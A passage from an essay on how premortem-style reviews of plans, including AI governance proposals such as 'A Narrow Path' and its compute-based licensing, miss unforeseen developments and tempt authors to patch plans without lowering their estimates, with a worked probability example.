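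A review also can't account for technology that nobody has thought of yet. *A Narrow Path* ties licences largely to the computing power used in training. Soon after it appeared, developers were getting much better results by letting models compute for longer when they answer, which doesn't count toward a limit on training. Chinese developers also nearly matched the performance of much larger Western models with far less training. A good reviewer in October 2024 could have predicted that thresholds would become outdated, but probably not how quickly.

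Authors are also tempted to repair a plan's story without revising their estimate. *The Premortem* (2017), by Adam Smith, Esq., quotes Daniel Kahneman, who liked premortems but guessed that holding one just before a plan's adoption would lead people to tweak the plan rather than abandon it. Veinott and colleagues saw something like this in the students whose confidence recovered once they had written solutions, which existed only on paper, as did the extra verification programme in *AI 2040*.

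Suppose a review finds four independent weaknesses that the author had never considered, and the plan has a 70 per cent chance of surviving each. Together they multiply its chance of success by 0.7 to the fourth power, or about 0.24. The author then writes a repair for each weakness, and each repair has a 50 per cent chance of removing it completely. The plan's chance of surviving each weakness rises to 85 per cent, and the combined factor rises to about 0.52. The repairs have more than doubled the plan's chance of success, but the author should still give it only about half the chance they gave it before the review, because their original estimate left out all four weaknesses.
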